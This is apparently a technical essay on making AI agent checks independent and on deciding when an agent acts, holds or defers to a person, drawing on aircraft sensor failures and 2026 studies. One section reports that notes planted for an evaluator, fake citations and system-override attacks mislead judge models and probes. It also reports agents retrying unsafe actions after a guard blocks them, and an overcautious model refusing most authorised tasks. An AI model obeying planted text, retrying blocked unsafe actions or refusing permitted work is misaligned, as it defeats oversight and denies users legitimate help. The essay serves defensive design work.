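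The monitoring system gave no warning of the blockage, according to the BEA findings in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate its stall protection, which never activated because of the two frozen sensors. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning, but the crew lost control during the recovery. The crew also contributed to the accident by improvising the demonstration at a dangerously low altitude and not correcting the nose-up trim.

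One onboard computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The aircraft detected that the two figures differed and displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

AI agents also overlook evidence of this kind. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model review 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

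A similar fault in 2014 shows how a vote can go wrong. Two of the three sensors froze on an A321 carrying 109 people as it climbed after leaving Bilbao in Spain. According to the interim report by the German air accident investigators, BFU (2015), the flight computers calculate the mean of the three angles and reject any sensor that differs from it by more than a set amount. As long as the first two sensors pass this test, the computers use only those two for their calculations.

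Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly shows 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so the stuck sensors are each 1 degree away from it and the working one is 2 degrees away. Whenever two sensors agree and a third differs, the third is twice as far from the mean as the other two, so it is the first to exceed the allowed distance, even if it is the only one that is right.

On the A321, the frozen sensors made the computers treat the angle of attack as too high. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The computers then rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The captain stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the control stick and had to keep pulling to stay level.

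The aircraft's fault system also flagged the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed that sensor's data if necessary, but this made no difference. After looking at the values from all three sensors, the technicians suspected that the first two were frozen. The crew switched off the second sensor's unit, which disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally enough to land safely.

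Comparing the sensors with one another could not show which were faulty, but checking each sensor's readings over time might have. Both frozen sensors had given constant readings for more than six minutes before the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, and a working sensor's reading would normally vary during a climb. The same test can help an agent when two tools agree with each other but not with a third. If a stock count has not changed during a busy morning of sales, the tool that returned it may be reading an old copy, even if other tools return the same number.

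## Finding what two checks have in common

Designers can look for common causes of failure before an agent relies on two checks. They list everything each check depends on, mark what appears in both lists, then break a shared item in a test to see whether both checks go wrong.

### Mapping the failure surfaces

Nine entries cover most of a check's failure surface:

| Entry | What to write down | Example of a fault |
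|---|---|---|
| Original source | Who or what first recorded the fact | A clerk enters a delivery twice |
| Copy or cache | The stored copy that the check reads | The 09:00 copy is corrupt |
| Extraction job | The program that moves or converts the data | The job skips one site |
| Interface | The API or command that returns the result | The API ignores a filter |
| Credentials | The account that the check logs in with | The account can't see York's stock |
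| Parser | The code that turns the response into values | The code reads "1,200" as 1 |
| Clock | What supplies the times and dates | The clock runs an hour slow |
| Model | The model that interprets the result, and its instructions | The model confuses two products |
| Text the model reads | Any outside text that reaches the model | A web page states a false price |

Shared credentials are easy to overlook. Two unrelated tools that log in with the same account may both leave out the records that the account isn't allowed to read, and neither will report an error.

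The model entry should include the model's family as well as its name. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker tends to miss another model's errors if the two share a model family, prompt style or training data. Shared instructions can cause the same problem in models from different families. In a pilot reported in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models from different developers both treated any change of version number as a failure until the researchers reworded the prompt.

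The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property and the two checks that are supposed to confirm it.
2. Work backward from each check's verdict to the original source, filling in the nine entries.
3. Mark each entry as shared, separate or unknown, and treat unknown entries as shared.
4. For each shared entry, write down a fault that would mislead both checks without causing an error message.
5. Introduce that fault in a test system and see whether both verdicts change.

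The tool-call record contains some of the entries, such as the lineage and the tool's version. Engineers usually have to get the rest from configuration files and the people who run each system. Bara found that comparing the wording of the results is no substitute for this information.

The map also lets a checker describe its verdict precisely. Wang and colleagues recommend stating what a check examined and where, separately from how confident the checker is. "Two searches found $18 on the supplier's page" is more useful than "price verified, 95% confident" because it shows that the price has only one source.

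### Two search tools and two log readers

Suppose the shop's agent wants to confirm that a supplier charges $18 for a desk lamp. It uses search tools from two different companies, and both return the supplier's product page:

| Entry | First search tool | Second search tool | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Supplier's product page | Same page | Yes |
| Copy or cache | First company's copy, from Monday | Second company's copy, from Wednesday | No |
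| Extraction job | First company's web crawler | Second company's web crawler | No |
| Interface | First company's API | Second company's API | No |
| Credentials | First company's key | Second company's key | No |
| Parser | Harness's page-to-text converter | Same converter | Yes |
| Clock | Harness's clock | Same clock | Yes |
| Model | Agent's model | Same model | Yes |
| Text the model reads | The page's text | Same text | Yes |

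This pair can expose an outdated copy or a fault in one company's API, but not a wrong price on the page or a converter that picks up the neighboring lamp's price. The supplier's latest invoice would be a better second source, unless the supplier generates both the invoice and the page from the same faulty price list.

Two pages can have the same weakness. If a distributor copied the $18 from the supplier's site, the distributor's page adds no new evidence about the price. The first entry should name whoever first recorded the fact, even if finding that source takes several steps.

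The second example compares the get_logs wrapper with reading the log files directly, which Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest doing over SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine:

| Entry | get_logs | Direct file access | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Messages the application writes | Same messages | Yes |
| Copy or cache | Log that Kubernetes keeps | File beside the application | Unknown |
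| Extraction job | None | None | No |
| Interface | Kubernetes | SSH | No |
| Credentials | Kubernetes account | SSH key | No |
| Parser | The wrapper's code | A plain file reader | No |
| Clock | The machine's clock | Same clock | Yes |
| Model | Agent's model | Same model | Yes |
| Text the model reads | Log messages | Same messages | Yes |

It is unknown whether one log is a copy of the other, because that depends on how someone set up the application. The application may write separate logs to the two places or send everything to one.

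The two routes share the machine's clock as well as the application's own messages. If the clock runs an hour slow, both logs could place an error before the software update that caused it, and an agent might wrongly rule out the update.

### Breaking a shared entry

A map may be wrong, so it is worth testing. Trying every combination of faults quickly becomes impractical, since even nine entries have 511 combinations. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how Netflix narrowed the search with lineage-driven fault injection. The method starts with a successful request, traces the services that contributed to it, and works out which faults could have made it fail. If a system has two ways to produce a result, a fault matters only if it blocks both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same backward reasoning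 to AI agents.

A single fault in an entry that two checks share can affect both, so testers should start with the shared entries and make each one return a plausible wrong value. Switching off a shared database would only show that both checks report an error when it is down, and an obvious error is much less dangerous than a plausible wrong value.

In the earlier stock example, stock_lookup and order_ledger both relied on the same delivery records. To test this, an engineer could enter a delivery of 20 lamps twice in a test copy of the system and ask both tools for the total. The possible outcomes are:

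| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both tools report 20 lamps too many | The delivery records are a common cause |
| Only one tool reports 20 too many | The other tool uses different records or removes duplicates |
| Neither total changes | The fault may not have reached the tools, for instance because both read an older copy |
| A tool returns nothing | The fault may also have broken the tool or the test's reporting |

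The third outcome can look like proof that the checks are robust even when the test is faulty. To catch this, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including a control that should fail. Here, the engineer could change the total that stock_lookup itself reads and confirm that the tool's answer changes.

The fourth outcome occurred at Netflix, where some of the injected faults also disabled the mechanism that reported errors. Alvaro and colleagues counted missing reports as failures and investigated them. They also applied each fault to several requests and recorded a bug only if more than 75% of those requests failed. Repeating a test is just as useful with language models, whose verdicts can vary between runs.

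### A shared input behind separate tools

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) shows how a check can be independent of one fault but not of another. Zhang gave small language models the verdicts of four programs that classify network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. When Zhang made three of the programs report the same wrong answer, no model working from the verdicts alone was right more than 13% of the time. When the models followed the wrong answer, 95% of their explanations cited the number of programs that agreed.

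Zhang then added a check that compared the traffic directly with known examples. This raised accuracy to between 84% and 88% with three corrupted programs, because the corruption changed only the programs' reports, which the check didn't use.

But the check and at least three of the four programs read the same measurements of the traffic. Zhang acknowledges that an attacker who disguised the traffic would change the data that all of them use. These measurements would be a shared entry on a map. A fault in the programs would not affect the check, but a fault in their shared input could, so calling two checks "independent" makes little sense without naming the fault.

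A separate check can also introduce errors. When Zhang gave 5% to 30% of the known examples the wrong label, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The combined system made much the same mistakes, even when all four programs were right. Treating the check as a fifth vote worked better when at most one program was corrupted, and worse when two or more were.

### A new model or a new source

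Zheng and colleagues measured how much a second check helps when it uses a different model, a different source or both. Their experiment covers agents that propose changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering someone's access rights. It defines three views of the data:

- **A** is what the agent read before it proposed the change.
- **A′** is a second interface to the same upstream data as A.
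- **B** is a separate copy with its own update delays.

One task is to migrate a database's schema, or structure, from version 4 to version 5. The migration is safe only if the new schema is compatible with the old one and someone has approved the change. Suppose a manager revokes the approval, but A and A′ still show it. Two different models can read A′ and both judge the migration safe. A guard that tests only for compatibility and repeated execution will also let it through. Only a check that reads an up-to-date B will reveal the revocation.

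The benchmark has 48 kinds of task, and the researchers set aside 16 of them for the main test. In that test, the agents proposed 849 unsafe changes. The first check was always the model Qwen3-4B reading A′. The second was either another run of Qwen3-4B or a different model, Phi-4-mini, and it read either A′ or B. A change went ahead only if both checks approved it.

The share of unsafe changes that both checks approved was:

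| Second check | Reads A′ | Reads B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source but not the model cut false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (95% interval 33.1 to 47.9), compared with 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5) for changing the model but not the source. Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar result with simple rule-based checkers whose own errors were independent, so the effect of changing the source doesn't depend on one pair of language models. Pairs of different checkers approved 65.9% of unsafe changes when they shared a source and 22.8% when they didn't.

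The results by type of fault show why the source mattered:

| Fault | Same model, A′ | New model, A′ | Same model, B | New model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is stale | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| A and A′ share a stale source | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Partial update | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous commit | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source is degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

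When A and A′ were both stale, a new model reading A′ mostly approved the same unsafe changes. When the new model read B instead, the two-model pair's approvals fell from 81.7% to 7.3%. When only A was stale, A′ was still correct, so even a second run of the same model on A′ did fairly well. When every source was degraded, B was stale too, and the two-model pair still approved 41.4% of unsafe changes.

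Zheng and colleagues recommend treating checks that share a lineage as a single point of failure, even if they use different models. The results support this, but how much a separate source helped also depended on how accurate B was. Qwen3-4B approved 75.0% of unsafe changes when it read A′ alone and 37.3% when it read B alone. Requiring both checks to approve lowered this only to 33.3%, so most of the improvement came from B being right more often. If B had misled the model as often as A′ did, requiring both approvals would still have let through about 56% of unsafe changes (0.75 × 0.75), even with fully independent errors.

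The 22.9% figure for a new model and a new source also overstates the benefit of combining them. Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of safe changes when it read B. One rejection was enough to block a change, so the pair must have blocked at least that share of safe changes. The pair that used Qwen3-4B for both checks blocked between 26.5% and 38.6% of them, based on the error rates of each check. Many teams would prefer the Qwen3-4B pair, even though it approved more unsafe changes. Phi-4-mini's high rejection rate may also explain why adding it helped when every source was degraded.

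The percentages probably won't carry over to real systems, because the researchers built the scenarios, chose how often each source failed, and used models small enough to run on a laptop. They also supplied the lineage of each view, which engineers would normally have to work out themselves. Reading a separate source also takes more resources, and the next section covers that trade-off.

### When a better source doesn't help

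Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 240 questions from FinQA, which require calculations from tables in company financial reports. They corrupted some of the tables and asked the same two models to check an agent's answers. This time, a new source gave no advantage. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, right or wrong.

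A gap of three percentage points may be due to chance, but a useful check should have done much better with the correct table. The models probably couldn't do the task well enough to benefit from the table. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a separate source helps only if the checker can interpret it.

Another test with financial documents did find a large source effect. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, changed one figure in the passage a model used to answer each question. They then checked the answer against either the altered passage or the original:

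| Model that wrote the answer | Questions | Caught with the altered passage | Caught with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 40 | 68% | 90% |

The two studies' results may differ because they set different tasks. The checkers in the FinQA test had to judge whether a calculation was right, while the *FinVeriQA* test concerned single figures in a passage. A checker with the original can catch a changed figure without any financial reasoning.

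Even so, the *FinVeriQA* results are a best case, as Rajpurohit and colleagues acknowledge, because the original passage was always correct. Checking against the original source also didn't help catch other kinds of mistake. With unaltered passages, half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong, and the rate of undetected errors was the same with either check as with none. For example, a model can take the wrong year's revenue from a correct passage, giving a figure that is in the source but doesn't answer the question.

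Asking the model again would not have revealed the altered figures either. Mistral-7B's repeated answers agreed with one another 55% of the time with unaltered passages and 59% with altered ones, even though the accuracy of its most common answer fell from 50% to zero.

A live run of *FinVeriQA* shows how a working check can miss an error when it relies on the same source as the answer. Someone asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, but the system loaded a sample file about AMD, a rival company. Software calculated the changes correctly from that file, a model described them as NVIDIA's, and a validator confirmed that every number matched the calculations. When the next question was about Alphabet, the system reused the same AMD data from its memory. The validator didn't compare the company in the file with the one in the question, which would have stopped both answers without a second source.

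### When the text misleads the checker

A model that judges a tool result by reading it is exposed to whatever text the result contains. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page, those instructions can reach both the agent and the model that checks its work. The two models share this input even if they come from different companies.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured this weakness in models that judge which of two answers is better. The test added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer, then counted how many correct verdicts it reversed:

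| Type of judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Four larger language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 14 decision models, which choose between fixed options without writing text | 0% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model | 77.3% |

The best judges almost always ignored the note, so the problem depends heavily on the model. But they were less resistant to text that contained no instructions. Adding fake citations to an answer changed about 30% of each larger tested model's verdicts. These judges compared written answers, not tool results, so the rates may differ for agents.

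Attacks can also affect detectors that never read the text themselves. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained linear probes to recognise wrong tool calls from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them under three kinds of attack. On the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for Qwen2.5-14B scored:

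| Condition | Probe's score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 |
| System override | 0.431 |

Under the system override attack, the probes did worse than chance, tending to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Three simpler measures of the model's uncertainty still scored between 0.730 and 0.758. The scores of the probes for two other models also dropped under this attack, but by less. This is only indirect evidence about checkers that read tool results, because the probes use the agent's own activations to flag wrong calls. But it shows that a detector may score worse under attack than on ordinary runs, and that results for one kind of attack may not apply to another.

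A common defence is to tell the checker not to follow instructions in the text it reads. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a prompt that puts all tool results, web pages and agent messages in a marked block of untrusted evidence. The prompt tells the checker to treat any instructions in the block as facts about what the agent saw, and never to follow them. This is sensible, but it doesn't address false evidence that contains no instructions, such as a fake citation.

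Asking narrower questions may help too. When Subramanian replaced the choice between two answers with a list of yes-or-no questions about each one, the note worked less often on eight of the nine vulnerable decision models.

Keeping the text away from the checker is safer still when the decision doesn't need it, which is another reason to let ordinary code compare numbers. Code can also be more accurate when nobody is attacking the system. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that operate desktop software, code that read each application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks. A model that judged the same runs from screenshots and the agent's action history agreed on 95.

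If a model makes the final judgment, software should give it each check's verdict in plain terms. Zhang examined 307 cases in which a model adopted a corrupted answer although the separate check pointed to the right one. In 88% of them, the model cited the check in its explanation as support for the wrong answer. The model had received the check's result as scores and often misread them. A later version stated which answer the check supported and made the model repeat that statement before deciding. The model then adopted a corrupted answer in only two cases. Zhang wrote that version after seeing the failures and treats its success as a hypothesis to test.

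## Deciding whether to act, hold or ask a person

The amount of evidence a gate requires before accepting an action, rather than blocking or deferring it, should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent may act in each. The examples here come from the lamp shop:

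| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Look up stock | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Edit a private draft order | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Reserve 40 lamps | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Change a colleague's access rights | Ask each time |
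| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Email a price to a customer | Never act alone |

An action with an undo command is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Undoing can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the later edit was lost every time. A safer undo first checks whether the file has changed and defers if it has.

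Harm needs to be assessed separately from reversibility, because a customer who is refunded for a wrong charge may already have missed a rent payment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automation and adds four others: the severity of the harm, the time available for review, whether there is an independent check, and an attacker's ability to influence the inputs.

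Designers have to assign the classes themselves. Classes derived from the tools' own hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. Those labels are also debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a stricter class.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls and judged 0.8% irreversible. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share may be higher elsewhere. Requiring approval for compensable actions as well leads to many more requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to records of 1,209 harmless benchmark runs and found that it would have required 1,904 approvals.

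### From verdict to decision

The gate can combine the class of the action with the verdict of the checks. A reasonable set of rules is:

| Verdict | Little harm and easy to undo | Serious harm or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between routes with separate lineages | Act | Act under an atomic guard, with a person's approval if the class requires it |
| Agreement between routes with a shared lineage | Act, and record that the fact has one source | Count it as one result and find another route |
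| Contradiction | Hold and run a check that can settle it | Do the same, then ask a person if the contradiction remains |
| No comparison | Act only if the cost of an error is acceptable | Hold, then find another route or ask a person |

Missing evidence shouldn't count as weak agreement.

### Resolving a contradiction

Suppose a customer orders 40 lamps. The tools stock_lookup and order_ledger both report 62 in stock, but shelf_count reports 35. A majority vote would accept the order. But stock_lookup and order_ledger use the same delivery records, so one mistake in those records could make both wrong, like the two frozen sensors on the A321.

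Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose listing the situations that could explain the evidence and asking whether the action would be safe in each:

| Explanation | True stock | Order for 40 | Order for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf sensors miss lamps in boxes | 62 | Safe | Safe |
| A clerk entered a delivery twice | 35 | Unsafe | Safe |

An order for 10 lamps can go ahead before the contradiction is resolved, because it is safe under either explanation. The order for 40 needs a check whose result depends on which explanation is right. A count by staff is worth the trouble because it would return 62 under one explanation and 35 under the other, while another query of the delivery records would return 62 under both.

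If W is the set of explanations that remain plausible, the rule is to act only when the action is safe in every member of W. Under the assumptions of Akewar and Ranjan,

P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β,

where α is the chance of wrongly discarding the true explanation and β is the chance that it was never on the list.

In a simulation of the rule with α set at 5%, an agent that acted on the most likely explanation was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. Requiring actions to be safe under every plausible explanation reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent gave up in 52.8% of cases. When the agent could run one targeted check, it gave up in 2.4% of cases and was unsafe in 2.6%.

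The choice of check mattered most when records conflicted. An agent that tested one explanation at random was unsafe in 8.2% of these cases, compared with 1.2% for an agent that chose its checks to settle whether the action was safe. The second agent could use up to two checks, so the comparison slightly favours it.

Real contradictions will be harder to resolve than the simulated ones, which each had three to six possible explanations and checks that always gave a correct answer. When the researchers left the true explanation off the list in about 10% of cases, the unsafe rate rose to 10.1%.

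### Comparing policies for the gate

Zheng and colleagues compared complete policies for a gate, using the benchmark and the separate data source described in the previous section. Each policy received the same proposed actions from 16 kinds of task. For N proposals, let Uᵢ be 1 if the agent carried out proposal i unsafely, Sᵢ be 1 if the task's goal was safely met, and Dᵢ be 1 if the gate deferred to a person. Then:

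- **Unsafe rate** = ΣUᵢ / N.
- **Safe coverage** = ΣSᵢ(1 − Dᵢ) / N, the share of tasks safely completed without a person.
- **Deferral rate** = ΣDᵢ / N.
- **Cost** is the average number of units spent per task. A check of the agent's own upstream data costs 1, an exact guard 2, a check of the separate source 3 and a person's decision 10.

An exact guard is code that tests whichever of the action's conditions the target system can evaluate. The main results were:

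| Policy | Unsafe | Safe coverage | Deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| One model check, same upstream data | 33.2% | 50.3% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Majority of three runs of that check | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| One model check, separate source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Exact guard, then separate source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.82 |
| Selected mix | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 4.96 |

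Running the same check three times used 3 units instead of 1 and prevented nothing extra. Checking the separate source once also used 3 units, but halved the unsafe rate.

The guard followed by the separate source was the safest policy that still completed some tasks without a person, but it sent more than half of the tasks to one. The mix sent tasks to a person much less often and completed more of them, but its risk was slightly higher. Sending tasks to a person accounts for nearly two thirds of each policy's cost, so both costs depend heavily on the price of that person's time.

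The unsafe rate counts unsafe actions per task, which makes cautious policies look safer than they are per action. The mix completed about 38% of tasks safely and 2% unsafely, so roughly 1 in 20 of the actions it allowed was unsafe. For the guard followed by the separate source, about 1 in 40 was unsafe.

### How the mix is selected

The mix is a lookup table that assigns a plan to each situation. Zheng and colleagues wrote 37 plans, such as "run the guard, then read the separate source if it passes". The situation depends only on what a real gate could observe: how old the agent's data is, what status its last tool call has, how healthy each source appears and whether a guard is available. If the training data has too few examples of a situation, the table uses a broader one.

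For each situation, the software picks the plan with the lowest value of

c − 4q + νr,

where c is the plan's cost, q its safe coverage, r its estimated unsafe rate and ν the price of an unsafe action. The estimate is r = (k + ½) / (n + 1) for k unsafe actions in n examples. A plan with no unsafe actions in 24 examples therefore still has an estimated rate of 2%, which stops the software from treating a short clean record as proof of safety.

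The penalty ν for an unsafe action determines how cautious the table's choices are. The software picks the option with the lower score. Using the overall figures with ν = 20, the separate source alone scores 4.5 and the guard followed by that source scores 7.7, so the software uses the separate source alone. With ν = 50, the scores are 9.4 and 8.0, so it adds the guard. The choice changes at about ν = 41, where the penalty for an unsafe action is four times the penalty for a decision by a person.

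The researchers then chose ν with eight other kinds of task. They started with the most cautious table, calculated an upper limit on its unsafe rate, and moved to a less cautious table as long as the limit stayed below 5%. They used the last table that passed. The calculation allows for similarities between tasks of the same kind, but it is approximate, so 5% is a target rather than a guarantee. Eight kinds of task were too few to establish a rate of 1% or 2%, and with those targets the gate deferred essentially everything.

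A mix can also make better use of a fixed budget. A version designed to use about the same budget as the single check of the separate source had an unsafe rate of 5.7%, compared with 16.5% for that check, and almost the same safe coverage. It went over budget in the test, using 3.37 units instead of 3.

### Faults the mix has not seen

The target did not hold for some new kinds of fault. Zheng and colleagues left out one kind at a time during selection, then tested the mix on that kind. The unsafe rate reached 26% for actions with unclear outcomes and 16% for partial updates. It stayed below 5% for the other kinds, but for one of them only because the gate deferred everything.

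A simpler policy, which used a single plan in every situation, was not reliably safer than the mix. It took no unsafe actions under either of the two faults that the mix failed on, but its unsafe rate was 18.1% when the agent's sources shared stale data. A team should therefore recalibrate after adding a tool or discovering a new kind of fault, and defer more often until it has enough examples.

### When the state changes after the check

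The lamp shop could run into the same problem as the booking agent that lost the last seat:

1. At 14:02:00, the agent reads that 41 lamps are free.
2. At 14:02:01, a separate source confirms the figure.
3. At 14:02:03, another customer buys 5 lamps, leaving 36.
4. At 14:02:05, the agent reserves 40.

A third check at 14:02:02 would also have been correct, but the shop would still have promised four lamps it didn't have.

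An atomic guard prevents this with a single database command:

```
UPDATE stock
SET free = free - 40
WHERE product = 'LAMP-20' AND free >= 40;
```

If 36 lamps are free, the database changes no rows, and the gate reports that the reservation failed.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a working web service and an SQLite database. They ran each policy through 216 episodes. In 36 of them, a second program changed the database between the last check and the agent's write. The policies that relied only on models' checks all carried out the same 12 unsafe actions in those episodes.

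They also tested a partial guard, which covered mechanical conditions and duplicate actions but not approvals. It let through 16 unsafe actions in the 36 episodes when it ran as a separate step before the write. It let through nine when it ran inside the write transaction, all of which broke conditions it didn't cover. The difference between 16 and nine was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A full guard, which tested every condition inside the transaction, let through none.

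The results for all 216 episodes were:

| Policy | Unsafe | Safely completed | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Two models, one reading fresh data | 5.6% | 40.7% | 0% |
| Partial guard before the write | 16.2% | 80.6% | 0% |
| Partial guard inside the write | 13.0% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Two models, then partial guard inside the write | 2.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Mix, with partial guard inside the write | 4.2% | 68.5% | 16.7% |
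| Full guard inside the write | 0% | 81.0% | 0% |

The two models had a lower unsafe rate than the partial guard mainly because they blocked so much, including about half of the tasks that the partial guard completed safely. The full guard avoided this trade-off and had no unsafe actions in 216 episodes, so its true unsafe rate in these conditions is probably below 1.4%. Zheng and colleagues recommend a full guard whenever the database can test every condition, and a mix of checks only when it can't.

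The researchers forced the race to happen, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The test used one local database and one competing program, a much simpler setup than a service spread over many machines.

### Choosing the guard's conditions

A guard can check the conditions or only whether the record has changed since the agent read it. The same four researchers compared these approaches in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), using PostgreSQL, another database system. In 1,600 trials with a harmless change, such as an updated audit note, a guard that checked the record's version number blocked 80% of the actions, while one that checked the conditions blocked none. Neither guard allowed an unsafe action when the conditions were complete.

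The version number has to come from the software that read the record. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Sometimes the model wrote a wrong number that happened to match the record's new version.

Checking conditions also has a weakness, because the guard can't test a condition that nobody wrote down. The researchers tried five hazards outside the stated conditions, such as an expired approval, and the condition guard let all five through. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed other tables. Using both guards may therefore be worth some needless blocks when an action is rare and has serious consequences.

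Conditions that depend on other tables need more care. In one test, the agent could delete a file only if no job referred to it. Adding a search for such jobs to the delete command worked when the reference already existed, but failed in all 100 trials where another program was adding a reference at the same time. Making both programs lock the file's record first prevented every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

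Some systems offer no way to test and act in one step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this problem in agents that use web browsers. The page can change while the model spends seconds deciding where to click, and the browser carries out the click anyway. The paper proposes checking the page again immediately before acting, which shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it. A late check can still help a lot. In the PostgreSQL tests, a separate check just before the write allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts when changes arrived at random times, but it failed whenever the researchers forced a change into the gap.

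### Why the gate must enforce its verdict

An agent that reconsiders after seeing better evidence will often still propose an unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 192 unsafe proposals. After the agents reread the same upstream data, 92.2% of their new proposals were still unsafe. After they read the separate source, 69.8% were.

A clear explanation can work better than raw data. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured how often four small models tried an unsafe action again after a guard had blocked it:

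| What the model received | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A notice that a condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The gate should therefore return a message such as "free >= 40 failed: 36 free". The message reduces pointless retries, but the gate still has to block the action because some models try again. Larger models may respond better to evidence than the models in either study.

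*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared written instructions with checks in the software that runs the tools. The test used 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server operations, and in 120 of them the agent lacked information, confirmation or permission. Software checks stopped the agent from acting in 87.5% to 90.8% of those 120 tasks for seven models, while instructions alone did so in 63.3% to 83.3%. In some of the remaining tasks, the agent declined to act before any check could run, so these were not failures.

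Instructions also made some agents too cautious. GPT-4o completed 79.2% of the 24 properly authorised tasks without instructions but 4.2% with them. It completed 91.7% with the software checks, but the prompt in that condition also told agents not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which may explain much of the recovery.

### Where to spend checks

In the live test by Zheng and colleagues, exact guards took milliseconds, while the vote between two models took a median of 6.4 seconds on one computer, including the time to load each model. It makes sense to run every applicable guard and save slower checks for decisions that still need them.

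The best check can also depend on whether the tools are working. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a check that uses few resources but becomes unreliable when a shared tool degrades, and another that stays reliable. The agent can't observe the degradation directly, but it sees signals such as mismatches between results.

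In their main example, a missed error costs 10 units. The cheap check costs 0.35 and the robust one 1.5. The published error rates imply that the cheap check catches 75% of errors in its input when the tool is healthy and 15% when it is degraded, while the robust check always catches 90%. If b is the probability that the tool is degraded, the robust check catches an extra 0.15 + 0.6b of the errors. About 32% of steps contain an error that a check could usefully catch, so the robust check is worth its extra cost when

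10 × 0.322 × (0.15 + 0.6b) > 1.15.

This is true when b is above about 0.345. One signal can be enough to cross that threshold. In the example, a mismatch appears 90% of the time when the tool is degraded and 2% when it is healthy. If b was 5% beforehand, a mismatch raises it to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70%.

Switching between checks in this way had an error rate of 13.7%, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed combination at the same cost. Switching did not help when the signal contained no information about the tool, or when the same check was best in both states.

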